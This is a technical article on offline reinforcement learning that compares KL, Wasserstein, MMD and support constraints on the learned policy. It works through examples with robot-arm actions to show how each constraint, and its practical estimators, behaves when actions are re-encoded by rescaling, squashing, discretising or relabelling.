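# KL, Wasserstein, MMD and support constraints in offline reinforcement learning: how each depends on the way actions are encoded

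## Offline reinforcement learning, behaviour constraints and the encoding of actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. At each step it observes a state s (such as the joint angles of a robot arm), takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training normally uses trial and error to search for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

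In offline reinforcement learning, a program has to learn the best policy it can from a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) collected earlier, without taking any actions itself. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. Letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable, but existing treatment histories record the actions that doctors chose.

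The behaviour policy, β, is the policy that generated the data. Several people or programs may have contributed to one dataset, so Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define β as the dataset's conditional distribution of actions given states. The algorithm is not given a formula for β, so a method that needs β's densities, or several samples from β in one state, usually fits a model to the data and uses that instead.

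Many offline methods keep the learned policy π close to the behaviour policy β, which requires a measure of closeness between two distributions over actions. Any such measure operates on actions encoded as numbers, and the same arm movement can be logged as 0.5 radians, 28.6 degrees or bin 14. Whether the choice of encoding affects the learned policy depends on the measure.

### How unseen actions acquire inflated values

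Most of the methods at issue learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount γ is a little below 1. The value of a step equals its reward plus the discounted value of the next step, and training exploits this. For each transition in the dataset, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

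r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action that the learned policy picks in s′, or, in Q-learning, the action with the highest estimated Q there. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the target contains the current estimate.

The dataset supplies r and s′ but not a′, and it may contain no example of a′ being taken in a state like s′. A neural network still outputs a value for that pair. Such values can be too high or too low, but maximisation selects the ones that are too high. Suppose every action in s′ has a true value of 10, the data cover two of them, and the network has learned both correctly. For a third, unseen action it outputs 4 or 16 with equal probability, which is correct on average. The maximum over the three is then 10 or 16 with equal probability, or 13 on average. With twenty unseen actions and independent errors, the maximum is almost certainly 16. At γ = 0.99, that excess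 of 6 adds 5.94 to the target one step earlier, 5.88 to the target before that, and so on.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, named this bootstrapping error and wrote down its recursion. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the estimate after k rounds and the true optimal value, and let δₖ(s, a) be the fresh error that round k introduces. Then

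ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)].

If the fresh error is at most δ everywhere, the accumulated error settles at no more than δ / (1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. There is no reason to expect a small δ for out-of-distribution actions, which β takes rarely or never in a given state, because training never directly reduces their error.

An agent that can act corrects an overestimate by trying the overvalued action, collecting a poor reward and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, isolated the effect of acting by comparing two agents that ran the same algorithm on the same data. One agent collected the data as it learned, while the other trained alongside it and never acted. The second agent failed, which Fujimoto and colleagues attributed to what they call extrapolation error. Kumar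 and colleagues observed inflated values directly when they trained a standard algorithm on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's actual returns were negative while its Q-values were large and positive, and more data did not close the gap. Data from a random policy, under which no action is unusual, caused much less trouble, which is decent evidence that unseen actions cause the problem. *SMAC* (2026), on carrying offline-trained policies over to online learning, still describes value errors as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome.

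One detail explains why the remedies act on actions and leave states alone. As Levine and colleagues point out, training evaluates Q only at states that the dataset contains, so the action is the only input that can be out of distribution. (Once the policy runs in the world, unfamiliar states become a problem as well.)

### Penalties and limits

Some methods respond by pushing down the Q-values of unfamiliar actions. The others constrain the policy, and they come in two forms. With a penalty, training solves

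maximise over π: E over states in the dataset of [ E over a ~ π of Q(s, a) − α D(π, β) ]

where D measures how far π(· | s) is from β(· | s), and α ≥ 0 sets the price of distance. With a hard limit, training solves

maximise over π: E over states in the dataset of [ E over a ~ π of Q(s, a) ], subject to D(π, β) ≤ ε.

Four families of D recur in the literature:

- KL divergence and the other f-divergences compare the probability densities that π and β give to the same action, through their ratio.
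- A Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving the probability in π onto β, given a ground metric that sets the distance between any two actions.
- MMD compares samples from π and β through a kernel, a function that scores how similar two actions are.
- A support constraint confines π to actions that β also takes, however rarely β takes them.

In practice, a limit can act much like a penalty. Kumar and colleagues' BEAR algorithm sets a limit of ε = 0.05 on MMD and enforces it by raising α during training when the measured D exceeds ε and lowering α when D falls below it. Wu and colleagues reran BEAR and found that α kept rising because the policy almost never met the limit, so the method in effect applied a large penalty. They also tried subtracting αD inside the bootstrapped target, which penalises a policy for its distance in later states too.

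Both the penalty weight α and the constraint threshold ε have to match the scale of D. Q is in units of reward, so α is in units of reward per unit of D. If D is a distance in centimetres, α is in reward per centimetre and ε is in centimetres. A value of α or ε copied from a paper into another project is still expressed in the paper's action units, unless D is dimensionless.

### Re-encoding the actions

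Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot arm whose dataset contains, for some state, forward movements of 4 cm and 5 cm. A new movement of 4.5 cm forward looks like a small departure from these, and a movement of 1 cm backward looks like a much larger one. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on the dataset recording actions in a coordinate where differences are meaningful. If the dataset stored motor commands on a logarithmic scale, or as arbitrary code numbers, subtracting one entry from another would give a different ranking or a meaningless one.

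A re-encoding is a map F from the old description of an action to a new one. It acts on whole policies by the pushforward: draw an action from β, apply F, and call the distribution of the result F#β. Formally, the probability that F#β gives to a set B of new codes is the probability that β gave to all the old actions that F sends into B. The same map turns π into F#π. A constraint is invariant under F if

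D(F#π, F#β) = D(π, β)

for every π and β.

When F is one-to-one, each new code takes the Q-value of the action it represents, so a policy's expected Q is unchanged. Only the D term can then move the optimum. This is an idealisation, because a network trained on rescaled inputs would also learn a somewhat different Q, but holding Q fixed isolates the constraint's effect.

For an arm with a shoulder, an elbow, a rotating wrist and a gripper, these are the changes that matter:

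- Uniform rescaling multiplies every coordinate by the same factor. Converting all joint angles from radians to degrees multiplies them by about 57.3.
- Per-coordinate rescaling uses different factors, as when the log gives the shoulder in degrees and the elbow in radians.
- A smooth nonlinear change stretches some regions more than others. The new code might be a squashing function of the elbow angle, steep in the middle and flat towards both ends, so that the same step in the code means a small rotation near the middle of the range and a large one near the ends.
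- Discretising replaces an angle by the number of the bin it falls in. All the angles within a bin become one action, and the map has no inverse.
- Relabelling permutes the codes of discrete actions. The gripper's "open, hold, close" may be 0, 1, 2 in one log and 2, 0, 1 in another.
- Several codes can stand for one action. A wrist orientation of −10° is also an orientation of 350°. Here the well-defined map runs from codes to actions, and some convention, or chance, decides which code the log contains.

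Per-coordinate rescaling is a routine preprocessing step, so it is easy to introduce without noticing. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips each action coordinate to its bounds and then scales it linearly to run from −1 to 1. If a shoulder has a range of ±90° and an elbow has a range of ±10°, one degree becomes about 0.011 at the shoulder and 0.1 at the elbow. In the new code, an elbow error therefore counts nine times as much as the same error at the shoulder. Clipping also changes the encoding, because it merges every command beyond a bound into one code.

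*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a learned encoding, in which a normalizing flow (an invertible neural network) turns latent actions into actions that the environment allows. The stored experience contains the latent actions. The change-of-density formula for such a map includes the determinant of its Jacobian, which measures how much the map expands or shrinks volume around each point. Constraining latent actions is generally different from constraining environment actions, even though every latent action corresponds to one physical movement.

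### A running example

The simplest case that distinguishes the families of constraints has a single state and a one-dimensional action. The action is the displacement of the arm's hand in centimetres. The behaviour policy β is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned policy π is normal with mean 1 and the same standard deviation, so it moves the hand 1 cm further forward on average. Multiplying all actions by 0.1 converts them to decimetres, and multiplying by 10 converts them to millimetres.

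| Unit | Factor | β: mean, standard deviation | π: mean, standard deviation | Gap between means | Gap in standard deviations of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimetres | 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Centimetres | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Millimetres | 10 | 0, 10 | 10, 10 | 10 | 1 |

The arm does the same thing in all three rows. In each, about 16% of π's actions fall more than two standard deviations from β's mean, compared with about 4.6% of β's own actions.

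### What "robust" can mean

People who call a constraint robust to the encoding may mean any of three properties, and a constraint can have one without the others.

Invariance is the strictest condition on the value of D. It requires D to be the same before and after the actions are re-encoded, so α and ε keep their meaning and don't need adjusting.

A weaker property is that re-encoding the actions changes D, but retuning α or ε undoes the effect. Suppose the gap between the two policies' means stands in for D, that this gap is 1 cm, and that π's expected Q is 2 units higher than β's. With α = 1 and actions in centimetres, π comes out ahead by 2 − 1 = 1. In millimetres the penalty is 10, so π falls behind by 8, and training that had to choose between the two would stay with β. The change of unit therefore changes what the arm does, but setting α to 0.1 restores the original result. In general,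 if a re-encoding turns D into cD for every pair of policies and in every state, then dividing α by c, or multiplying ε by c, restores the old optimum exactly. If the limit applies in each state separately, the same policies remain allowed under any strictly increasing transformation of D, provided ε is transformed in the same way. BEAR limits the average of D over states, so this broader result does not apply to it.

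Retuning ε fails when the re-encoding changes how policies rank by closeness. Suppose one candidate policy shifts the shoulder by 0.2 radians and another shifts the elbow by 0.3 radians. Limiting the size of the shift to ε = 0.25 allows only the shoulder candidate. If the shoulder is then recorded in degrees, its shift becomes about 11.5, while the elbow's is still 0.3. Any limit that allows the shoulder candidate now also allows the elbow candidate, so no value of ε recovers the original constraint.

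Even where retuning works in principle, it is hard to do offline. Wu and colleagues chose the strength of their constraints by searching over five values and scoring each resulting policy in the real environment. That is possible on a benchmark but not in a hospital, where the lack of such trials is the reason for working offline. The right α is also hard to guess. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) reports best values that differ up to 100-fold between environments when the Q term has no suitable normalisation. Those differences come from the relative scale of the two terms in the objective, not from re-encoded actions, but a careless choice of action units adds another factor of the same kind.

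The remaining property is continuity, which means that a small change of encoding causes only a small change in D. It matters most when the change affects only one of the two policies. Suppose the elbow angle in the data is always 30.0° and π has learned to output the same angle. A technician then recalibrates the sensor, and the converted log reads 30.1° while π still outputs 30.0°. Zhu and colleagues note that for two distinct points, the Wasserstein distance W1 is the distance between them, here 0.1, whereas the KL divergence is infinite. A measure can therefore be invariant when both policies go through the same one-to-one map, yet increase without bound when their encodings differ slightly. Unlike invariance, continuity cannot be defined without first choosing a distance between actions, because a change of encoding is small only relative to such a distance.

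## Why KL divergence does not change when actions are re-encoded one to one

When the learned policy π and the behaviour policy β go through the same one-to-one map, the KL divergence between them keeps its value exactly. In a given state, it is

KL(π, β) = E over a ~ π of log( π(a) / β(a) ) = ∫ π(a) log( π(a) / β(a) ) da

where log is the natural logarithm and a sum replaces the integral if actions are discrete. KL is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences, each of which comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

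D_f(π, β) = E over a ~ β of f( π(a) / β(a) ).

Setting f(t) = t log t in the f-divergence formula gives KL, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation. For any f, the formula depends only on the ratio of the densities at each action and the probabilities used to average over actions, and a one-to-one re-encoding changes neither.

### The Jacobian factor cancels

A density is probability per unit of action, so each density on its own does depend on the encoding. Let F be a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse, and let b = F(a) be the new code for action a. A short interval of width da around a has probability π(a) da under π. F turns it into an interval of width |F′(a)| da with the same probability, so the new density is

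π̃(b) = π(a) / |F′(a)|.

With several action coordinates, the determinant of the Jacobian (the matrix of F's partial derivatives) takes the place of F′(a). The factor depends on the map and the action but not on the policy, so β's density has the same divisor: β̃(b) = β(a) / |F′(a)|. Dividing one by the other gives

π̃(b) / β̃(b) = π(a) / β(a).

The averaging weights also match, because π̃(b) db = π(a) da. Therefore

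KL(F#π, F#β) = ∫ π̃(b) log( π̃(b) / β̃(b) ) db = ∫ π(a) log( π(a) / β(a) ) da = KL(π, β).

The same proof works for every f-divergence if we replace the logarithm with f and average under β. *The Optimal 'AND'* (2020) applies the same rule for densities to a family of divergences that includes the Hellinger distance and has KL as a limiting case.

In the running example, where π is β moved forward by one standard deviation, or 1 cm, the log ratio at a displacement of a centimetres is a²/2 − (a − 1)²/2 = a − ½. The average of a under π is 1, so KL is 0.5. If b is the displacement in millimetres, the log ratio is b/10 − ½ and the average of b under π is 10, so KL is again 0.5. The table also includes a nonlinear code, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of the displacement in centimetres, which maps the real line to the interval between −1 and 1.

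| Code for the action | π's density at 2 cm | β's density at 2 cm | Ratio | KL | Entropy of π | Entropy of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimetres | 2.42 | 0.540 | 4.48 | 0.5 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Centimetres | 0.242 | 0.0540 | 4.48 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Millimetres | 0.0242 | 0.00540 | 4.48 | 0.5 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| tanh of centimetres | 3.42 | 0.764 | 4.48 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the formula for any two normal distributions. With means m and standard deviations s, it is

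KL(π, β) = ½ [ (m_π − m_β)² / s_β² + log( s_β² / s_π² ) + s_π² / s_β² − 1 ].

Each length in the formula appears divided by another length, so the unit drops out.

Because re-encoding the actions does not change KL, it also does not change which policy a KL penalty selects. For a fixed Q and a penalty weight α, the best policy is proportional to β(a) exp( Q(a) / α ). Suppose Q rises by 2 for each centimetre of forward movement and α is 2. The best policy is then β moved forward by 1 cm, which is the π of the running example. In millimetres, Q rises by 0.2 per unit and β's variance is 100, so with the same α the shift is 100 × 0.2 / 2 = 10 mm, the same distance.

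KL stays the same even when the re-encoding F isn't smooth and the policies have no densities in the ordinary sense. Let r be the Radon–Nikodym derivative of π with respect to β, meaning the function that satisfies π(A) = ∫ over A of r dβ for every set A of actions. *Generalized Normalizing Flows via Markov Chains* (Hagemann, Hertrich and Steidl, 2022) defines KL as the average of log r under π, and as infinite if no such r exists. After re-encoding, the derivative is r(F⁻¹(b)), because F#π and F#β give each set of new codes the same probabilities that π and β gave the corresponding old actions. The derivative therefore takes the same values with the same probabilities, and KL is unchanged. This covers relabelling the gripper's commands, a map that has no Jacobian.

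Hagemann and colleagues use this identity to evaluate KL on either side of a normalizing flow during training. When a policy acts through an invertible flow, constraining KL on latent actions is therefore the same as constraining it on environment actions, provided the same flow maps the behavior policy β between the two spaces.

### Merging actions can only lower KL

If F sends several old actions to one new code, the ratio for that code is the average of the old ratios, weighted by β. Averaging discards some of the differences between π and β. For any map F, one-to-one or not,

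KL(F#π, F#β) ≤ KL(π, β).

By the data-processing inequality, applying the same map F to two action distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this for KL and a range of related divergences. It also holds when the map is random, such as a sensor that adds noise to every action. If F has an inverse, KL cannot increase under F or under its inverse, so it stays the same.

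Clipping merges actions in this way. Suppose the running example's log stores every displacement above 1 cm as 1 cm. Half of π's actions and about 16% of β's now share one code, and KL drops from 0.5 to about 0.425, although neither policy has changed. With a fixed threshold ε, a KL constraint computed on the clipped data therefore allows policies that it would have excluded on the original data. Binning actions has the same kind of effect.

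KL stays the same only if the ratio π/β was already constant across the actions that F merges. The same condition applies when one action has several codes. For example, the same wrist orientation might appear in the log as −10° in 70% of cases and as 350° in the rest. If π outputs the two codes in the same 70:30 proportion, the duplication doesn't change KL. If π always outputs −10°, KL is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, even though the wrist orientation is the same as in the data. If the log contains only 350° and π still outputs −10°, KL is infinite.

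### Entropy depends on the coordinates

Some algorithms reward a policy for being random, by adding a multiple of its entropy to the objective. For continuous actions this is the differential entropy, H(π) = −∫ π(a) log π(a) da. The formula contains one density instead of a ratio of two, so the Jacobian factor has nothing to cancel against:

H(F#π) = H(π) + E over a ~ π of log |det J(a)|.

A change of units has a constant Jacobian, so it changes every policy's entropy by the same amount. In the table, going from centimetres to millimetres adds log 10, or 2.30, to both entropies. The ranking of policies under an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient therefore stays the same. A fixed entropy floor, however, has to be adjusted, because a floor set in centimetres and reused in millimetres allows a normal policy to be ten times narrower than intended.

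The tanh code has a more serious effect. In centimetres, π and β have the same entropy, so an entropy bonus favours neither, but in the tanh code β's entropy is higher by 0.58. The bonus then favours β, which stays near the middle of the range, only because tanh compresses large displacements.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, examined this effect in training. Many controllers draw a latent action u from a normal distribution and then squash it with tanh to keep it within the motors' limits. According to the paper, soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, measures entropy after the squashing. Implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization, another standard algorithm) commonly measure it before, where entropy does not depend on the mean of u. After squashing, the gradient of entropy with respect to the mean is −2 E[tanh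 u], which pulls the mean back towards zero.

Their main task was a simulated leg with 80 muscles. They trained PPO with three random seeds per condition and measured the share of muscle commands within 5% of a limit. The share was 71% with a bonus for the entropy of u, 30% with no bonus and 19% with a bonus for the entropy of the squashed action. On a simulated dog that has to stand up, using separate code, the shares were 46%, 24% and 5%. This was all online training with no behaviour policy, but it shows that the choice of coordinates for entropy can change a policy considerably, even with a coefficient of only 0.001. It is less clear which choice earns more reward, because the highest return came with no bonus on the leg and with the squashed-action entropy bonus on the dog.

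Offline methods can run into the problem because KL itself contains an entropy term:

KL(π, β) = −H(π) − E over a ~ π of log β(a).

Re-encoding changes the expected log β term and the entropy by equal and opposite amounts. If an algorithm weights them separately, with α₁ on the log β term and α₂ on the entropy, re-encoding shifts its objective by (α₂ − α₁) E[log |det J(a)|]. Unless the two weights are equal, a nonlinear re-encoding will generally change which policy is optimal. Adding an offline KL penalty to an algorithm that already has an entropy bonus makes the weights unequal.

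### Capping the density ratio

Another way to limit π is to require π(a) / β(a) ≤ C for every action. Re-encoding actions one to one does not change this constraint, because the change-of-variables factor cancels in the ratio. The same cancellation occurs in PPO, which limits the ratio of the new policy to the previous one, so that ratio is the same whether the program computes it before or after the actions pass through tanh.

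Van Erven and Harremoës show that the logarithm of the largest ratio is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, and that it equals the logarithm of the largest value of π(A) / β(A) over all sets A of actions. With C = 5, anything that β does 2% of the time can make up at most 10% of what π does. Merging actions can lower the largest ratio but never raise it.

If the ratio is capped at C, KL is at most log C, because KL is the average log ratio and an average cannot exceed the largest value. The ratio can still exceed every cap when KL is small. In the running example, KL is only 0.5, but the ratio exp(a − ½) grows without limit as a increases. It passes 5 at about 2.1 cm, and about 13% of π's actions lie beyond that point.

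If π/β is capped at 5 and Q has no ties, the best policy draws actions from β and keeps only the fifth with the highest Q. Its KL divergence from β is log 5, or about 1.61. That fifth is a fifth of β's probability, not of the range of movement, so the rule does not depend on how actions are encoded.

### A limit on how much the value can change

A small KL also limits how far π's expected Q can be from β's. The argument goes through total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions:

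TV(π, β) = max over A of |π(A) − β(A)| = ½ ∫ |π(a) − β(a)| da.

Changing β into π means taking a total probability of TV away from some actions and giving it to others. In the worst case, all of it goes from the action with the lowest Q to the one with the highest, or the other way round. Hence

|E over π of Q − E over β of Q| ≤ (Q_max − Q_min) × TV(π, β) ≤ (Q_max − Q_min) × √( KL(π, β) / 2 ).

The second step is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation (TV) in terms of KL. Van Erven and Harremoës define TV as twice the quantity used here, so their version has a different constant. In the running example, TV is 0.38 and Pinsker's upper bound is 0.5. If Q lies between 0 and 10, the expected values differ by at most 3.8, or by at most 5 if only KL is known.

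The same bound applies to errors in Q, which are the reason for constraining the policy. Suppose the errors of the learned Q lie between −6 and 6 and TV is 0.1. The average error under π is then within 1.2 of the average error under β, where the network had data to learn from. If Q is very wrong for even one action, the range of the errors is large and the bound is weak. The bound also becomes useless once KL reaches 2, because the right-hand side is then the full range. Two normal policies with equal spread reach a KL of 2 when their means are two standard deviations apart.

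The argument does not use any distance between actions. Q can jump arbitrarily from one action to the next, and its range is the same in every encoding.

### The cost of ignoring distance

KL is infinite if π gives any probability to a set of actions that β never takes. The penalty is therefore the same whether π takes such actions once in a thousand decisions or every time. Total variation is 0.001 in the first case, if π otherwise matches β, and 1 in the second. Like KL, though, it does not depend on how far the new actions are from the ones β takes.

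Suppose that in some state the logged displacement is 0 mm in 98% of cases, 1 mm in 1% and 80 mm in 1%. One candidate policy always moves the hand 1 mm and another always moves it 80 mm. Both have a KL divergence from β of log 100, or about 4.6. The two values must be equal because swapping the codes for 1 mm and 80 mm is a one-to-one re-encoding that turns one candidate into the other and leaves β unchanged. A constraint that is invariant under every such re-encoding therefore cannot depend on how far apart actions are.

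The running example may seem to contradict this, since moving π from 1 cm to 2 cm away raises KL from 0.5 to 2. But the increase comes from β's density, which happens to fall with distance from its mean, and the effective unit of length is β's standard deviation. If β's standard deviation were 0.1 cm and π had the same spread, a shift of 1 cm would give a KL of 50. Data from a very consistent operator can therefore make a harmless deviation look enormous. (KL also penalises π for concentrating on a few of the actions that a random β takes, which is a separate complaint.)

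Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, presents KL's independence from coordinates as a virtue, on the view that the foundations of a theory should not depend on how someone chose to describe the distributions. KL, unlike differential entropy, meets this requirement. In offline learning, a KL constraint therefore doesn't require anyone to decide how many degrees of wrist rotation equal one centimetre of reach, or how far "open" is from "close". If the constraint did depend on such a decision, a wrong choice would distort it in every state.

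Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, object to the same property. They work on learning compact descriptions of images, where the usual objective is to maximise a KL divergence. A network can make that divergence large by picking up one small difference between images and ignoring everything else. They replaced KL with a Wasserstein distance and report that the resulting descriptions were more complete. This evidence is about images, so it applies to behaviour constraints only by analogy. Wasserstein also requires choosing a distance between data points, which KL does not. Ozair and colleagues assumed Euclidean distance in all their tasks, and wrote that the chosen distance should express prior beliefs about the task. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, places the two measures near opposite ends of a spectrum,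 with KL tied to likelihoods and Wasserstein to displacement.

The objection is partly right for a robot arm, because nearby movements usually have similar effects. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a network's estimate of Q is probably better for the new forward movement than for the backward one, but KL does not reflect this difference if β took neither. The objection is much weaker for gripper commands with arbitrary code numbers, and it can fail for the arm too when an extra millimetre determines whether the hand touches a glass. How well the network interpolates also depends on the coordinates in which it receives the actions. So even an exactly invariant constraint guards against errors in Q that change with the encoding.

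## How estimated KL penalties come to depend on the encoding

KL's invariance relies on the true densities of π and β, but an offline algorithm has only samples from β. *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that with continuous states there is just one sample per state, because the exact same state almost never recurs. Algorithms therefore either fit a model of β or train a second network to estimate the divergence from the samples. Both methods can introduce quantities measured in the units of the encoded actions.

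### Cloned behaviour policies

Wu and colleagues fit a cloned policy, β̂, by maximum likelihood, choosing the policy that gives the logged actions the highest average log density among those a given network can represent. They then estimate KL by drawing actions from π and averaging log π(a) − log β̂(a).

Estimated KL penalties can depend on the encoding because the program fits policies from a restricted set of models. Re-encoding subtracts log |F′(a)| from the log density of each action a under every model. By itself, this doesn't change which model fits best, and the term cancels in the log ratio. But the re-encoded models may fall outside the set. If the set contains only normal distributions, changing from centimetres to millimetres has no effect, because a normal variable multiplied by 10 is still normal. After a nonlinear change, the variable is no longer normal, so the program fits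 a different policy.

In the running example, a normal distribution fits β's displacements exactly if the log stores them in centimetres. Suppose the log instead stores the tanh of each displacement, and a program fits a normal distribution to those codes. The best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.63, and it puts about 11% of its probability on codes beyond ±1, which correspond to no displacement. The estimated KL of π rises from 0.5 to 1.06, and a policy identical to β gets a penalty of 0.28 instead of 0. Retuning α can't fix this, because the penalty now pulls π towards the badly fitted distribution instead of β.

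Limits on the standard deviation break even the invariance to units. Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.sac.policies* keeps the log standard deviation of soft actor-critic's policy between −20 and 2, so the standard deviation can't exceed about 7.4. In millimetres, both policies in the running example have a standard deviation of 10. The cap would lower both to 7.4, and the KL between the policies would be 0.92. The older Stable Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.sac.policies* has the same limits and adds one millionth to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Both libraries apply these constants to the learned policy, but a clone built from the same code would have them too.

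A lower limit matters most when the data are very consistent. If the elbow angle in the data is always 30.1°, the likelihood keeps rising as the clone's standard deviation shrinks, so the clone ends at the smallest value the program allows, σ_min. If π has the same standard deviation and its mean is off by d, then

KL(π, β̂) = d² / (2 σ_min²).

This is a squared distance in the units of the encoding, so with σ_min = 0.01, an error of 0.1° gives a KL of 50 if actions are logged in degrees and 0.015 if they are logged in radians.

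Squashing actions with tanh adds another fixed scale. Wu and colleagues pass a normal variable through tanh to keep actions between −1 and 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues, 2021) does the same with a mixture of five normal distributions. The program must first rescale the actions to fit this range, and halving a squashed normal variable does not produce another squashed normal variable. Mapping a shoulder's mechanical range of ±90° onto −1 to 1 therefore gives a different set of candidate clones from mapping a range of ±180°, although the two encodings differ only by a factor of 2.

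More flexible models reduce the dependence, since a model that can represent β in both encodings can recover it in both, but they can still fit poorly. Yang and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates actions from a random latent code, on a toy dataset with eight clusters of state–action pairs. It covered the clusters but also put probability in the gaps between them. A KL penalty based on such a model would penalize π too little for choosing actions in the gaps.

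### BRAC+ and an upper bound on KL

Even with a good clone, averaging log ratios over a few actions gives a noisy estimate, and evaluating a large model on many actions is slow. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, reduce the noise with an upper bound. Their clone is a conditional VAE with three parts: an encoder q(z | s, a) that turns an action into a normal distribution over latent codes z, a decoder p(a | s, z) that turns a latent code into a normal distribution over actions, and a standard normal prior p(z). The bound is

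KL(π, β̂) ≤ E over a ~ π, z ~ q(z | s, a) of [ KL(π, p(· | s, z)) + KL(q(· | s, a), p) ].

If π is also normal, both terms inside the brackets have exact formulas. The program still samples a and z, but it no longer has to average raw log ratios.

The paper's derivation replaces the decoder's log density at the action that produced z with an average over all of π, and wrongly marks the step as an equality. The result is still an upper bound, because KL is convex, but usually a looser one. The gap between the bound and the true KL is an average over actions drawn from π, so it can change as π learns, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it is constant for a given dataset and VAE and that the choice of threshold therefore absorbs it.

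Changing the units of the actions does not affect the bound if the encoder and decoder can adapt freely, but a nonlinear change does, because the decoder's output is normally distributed in one particular action encoding. The method also holds π's entropy at a chosen value, which has to change with the units, like any fixed entropy target.

### Discriminators with a limited slope

The second route avoids the clone. KL is also the solution of a maximisation problem:

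KL(π, β) = 1 + max over h of [ E over a ~ π of h(a) − E over a ~ β of exp h(a) ].

The formula reaches its maximum, which equals the KL, when h is the log ratio, log(π(a)/β(a)). Both averages can be estimated from samples alone, so h can be a trained network, called a discriminator. If h can be any function, the maximum is the same in every one-to-one encoding, because every function of the old encoding can be rewritten as a function of the new one.

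Wu and colleagues estimate KL and the Wasserstein distance W1, each with a discriminator h, and in both cases they add a gradient penalty with coefficient 5.0 when the slope of h exceeds 1. A maximum slope of 1 is part of the definition of W1 but an extra restriction for KL. This restriction makes the KL estimate depend on a ground metric, because the slope is the change in h per unit of distance between actions.

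Farnia and Tse (2018), in *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, work out what such a restriction does to a divergence. Their subject is generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images or other data by competing against a discriminator. Applied to KL on a bounded set of actions, with the slope of h strictly limited to 1, their result turns the maximum into

min over μ of [ W1(π, μ) + KL(μ, β) ]

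where μ ranges over all distributions of actions. The estimate charges for moving π's probability to μ by distance, and for the remaining difference between μ and β by density ratio. *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (2020) gives a formula of the same kind for other f-divergences and other restrictions on the discriminator.

In the running example, the log ratio is a − ½. Its slope is 1 per centimetre, exactly at the limit, so the estimate equals the true KL of 0.5. In millimetres the slope is 0.1 and the estimate is again 0.5. In decimetres the slope is 10, which is above the limit. The μ that minimises the total is then β moved forward by 0.1 cm. The W1 distance from π to this μ is 0.09 (the remaining 0.9 cm, in decimetres) and the KL term is 0.005, for a total of 0.095. This is close to the W1 distance between π and β, which is 0.1 in decimetres, so the supposed KL penalty has become almost a pure Wasserstein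 penalty.

Wu and colleagues' implementation would give different numbers, because their penalty discourages steep slopes without forbidding them and their formula for KL uses −exp h as the discriminator. But the slope is still measured per unit of action code. They searched the same five values of α, from 0.1 to 10, for the clone-based and discriminator-based KL, even though a slope limit can make the discriminator-based KL much smaller. They report that the discriminator-based penalties seem more sensitive to hyperparameters, and suggest that the more complex training procedure may be why. The scale of the actions could also contribute, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

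The slope limit does make the estimated KL continuous. For the recalibrated elbow sensor, where exact KL is infinite, the slope-limited estimate is 0.1 in degrees and 0.0017 in radians. An algorithm that tolerates small recalibrations in this way has to measure their size in the encoding's units.

### Fisher divergence

Kostrikov and colleagues constrain π through the Q-function. Their method, Fisher-BRC, writes Q as the clone's log density plus a learned offset:

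Q(s, a) = O(s, a) + log β̂(a | s).

A policy that maximises Q then stays near the data unless the offset outweighs the log density. Training improves the policy by following the gradient of Q with respect to the action, so Kostrikov and colleagues penalise the offset's part of that gradient. They add

λ E over a ~ π of ‖∇ₐ O(s, a)‖²

to the loss for Q, with λ = 0.1 by default. The penalty corresponds to a Fisher divergence, which compares the gradients of two log densities (known as scores):

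Fisher(π, β) = E over a ~ π of ‖∇ₐ log π(a) − ∇ₐ log β(a)‖².

The policy proportional to exp Q(s, a) has score ∇ₐQ, and subtracting the clone's score leaves ∇ₐO. Taking the gradient removes the normalising constant, which is hard to compute for continuous actions. In practice, actions from the trained policy replace actions from this ideal one.

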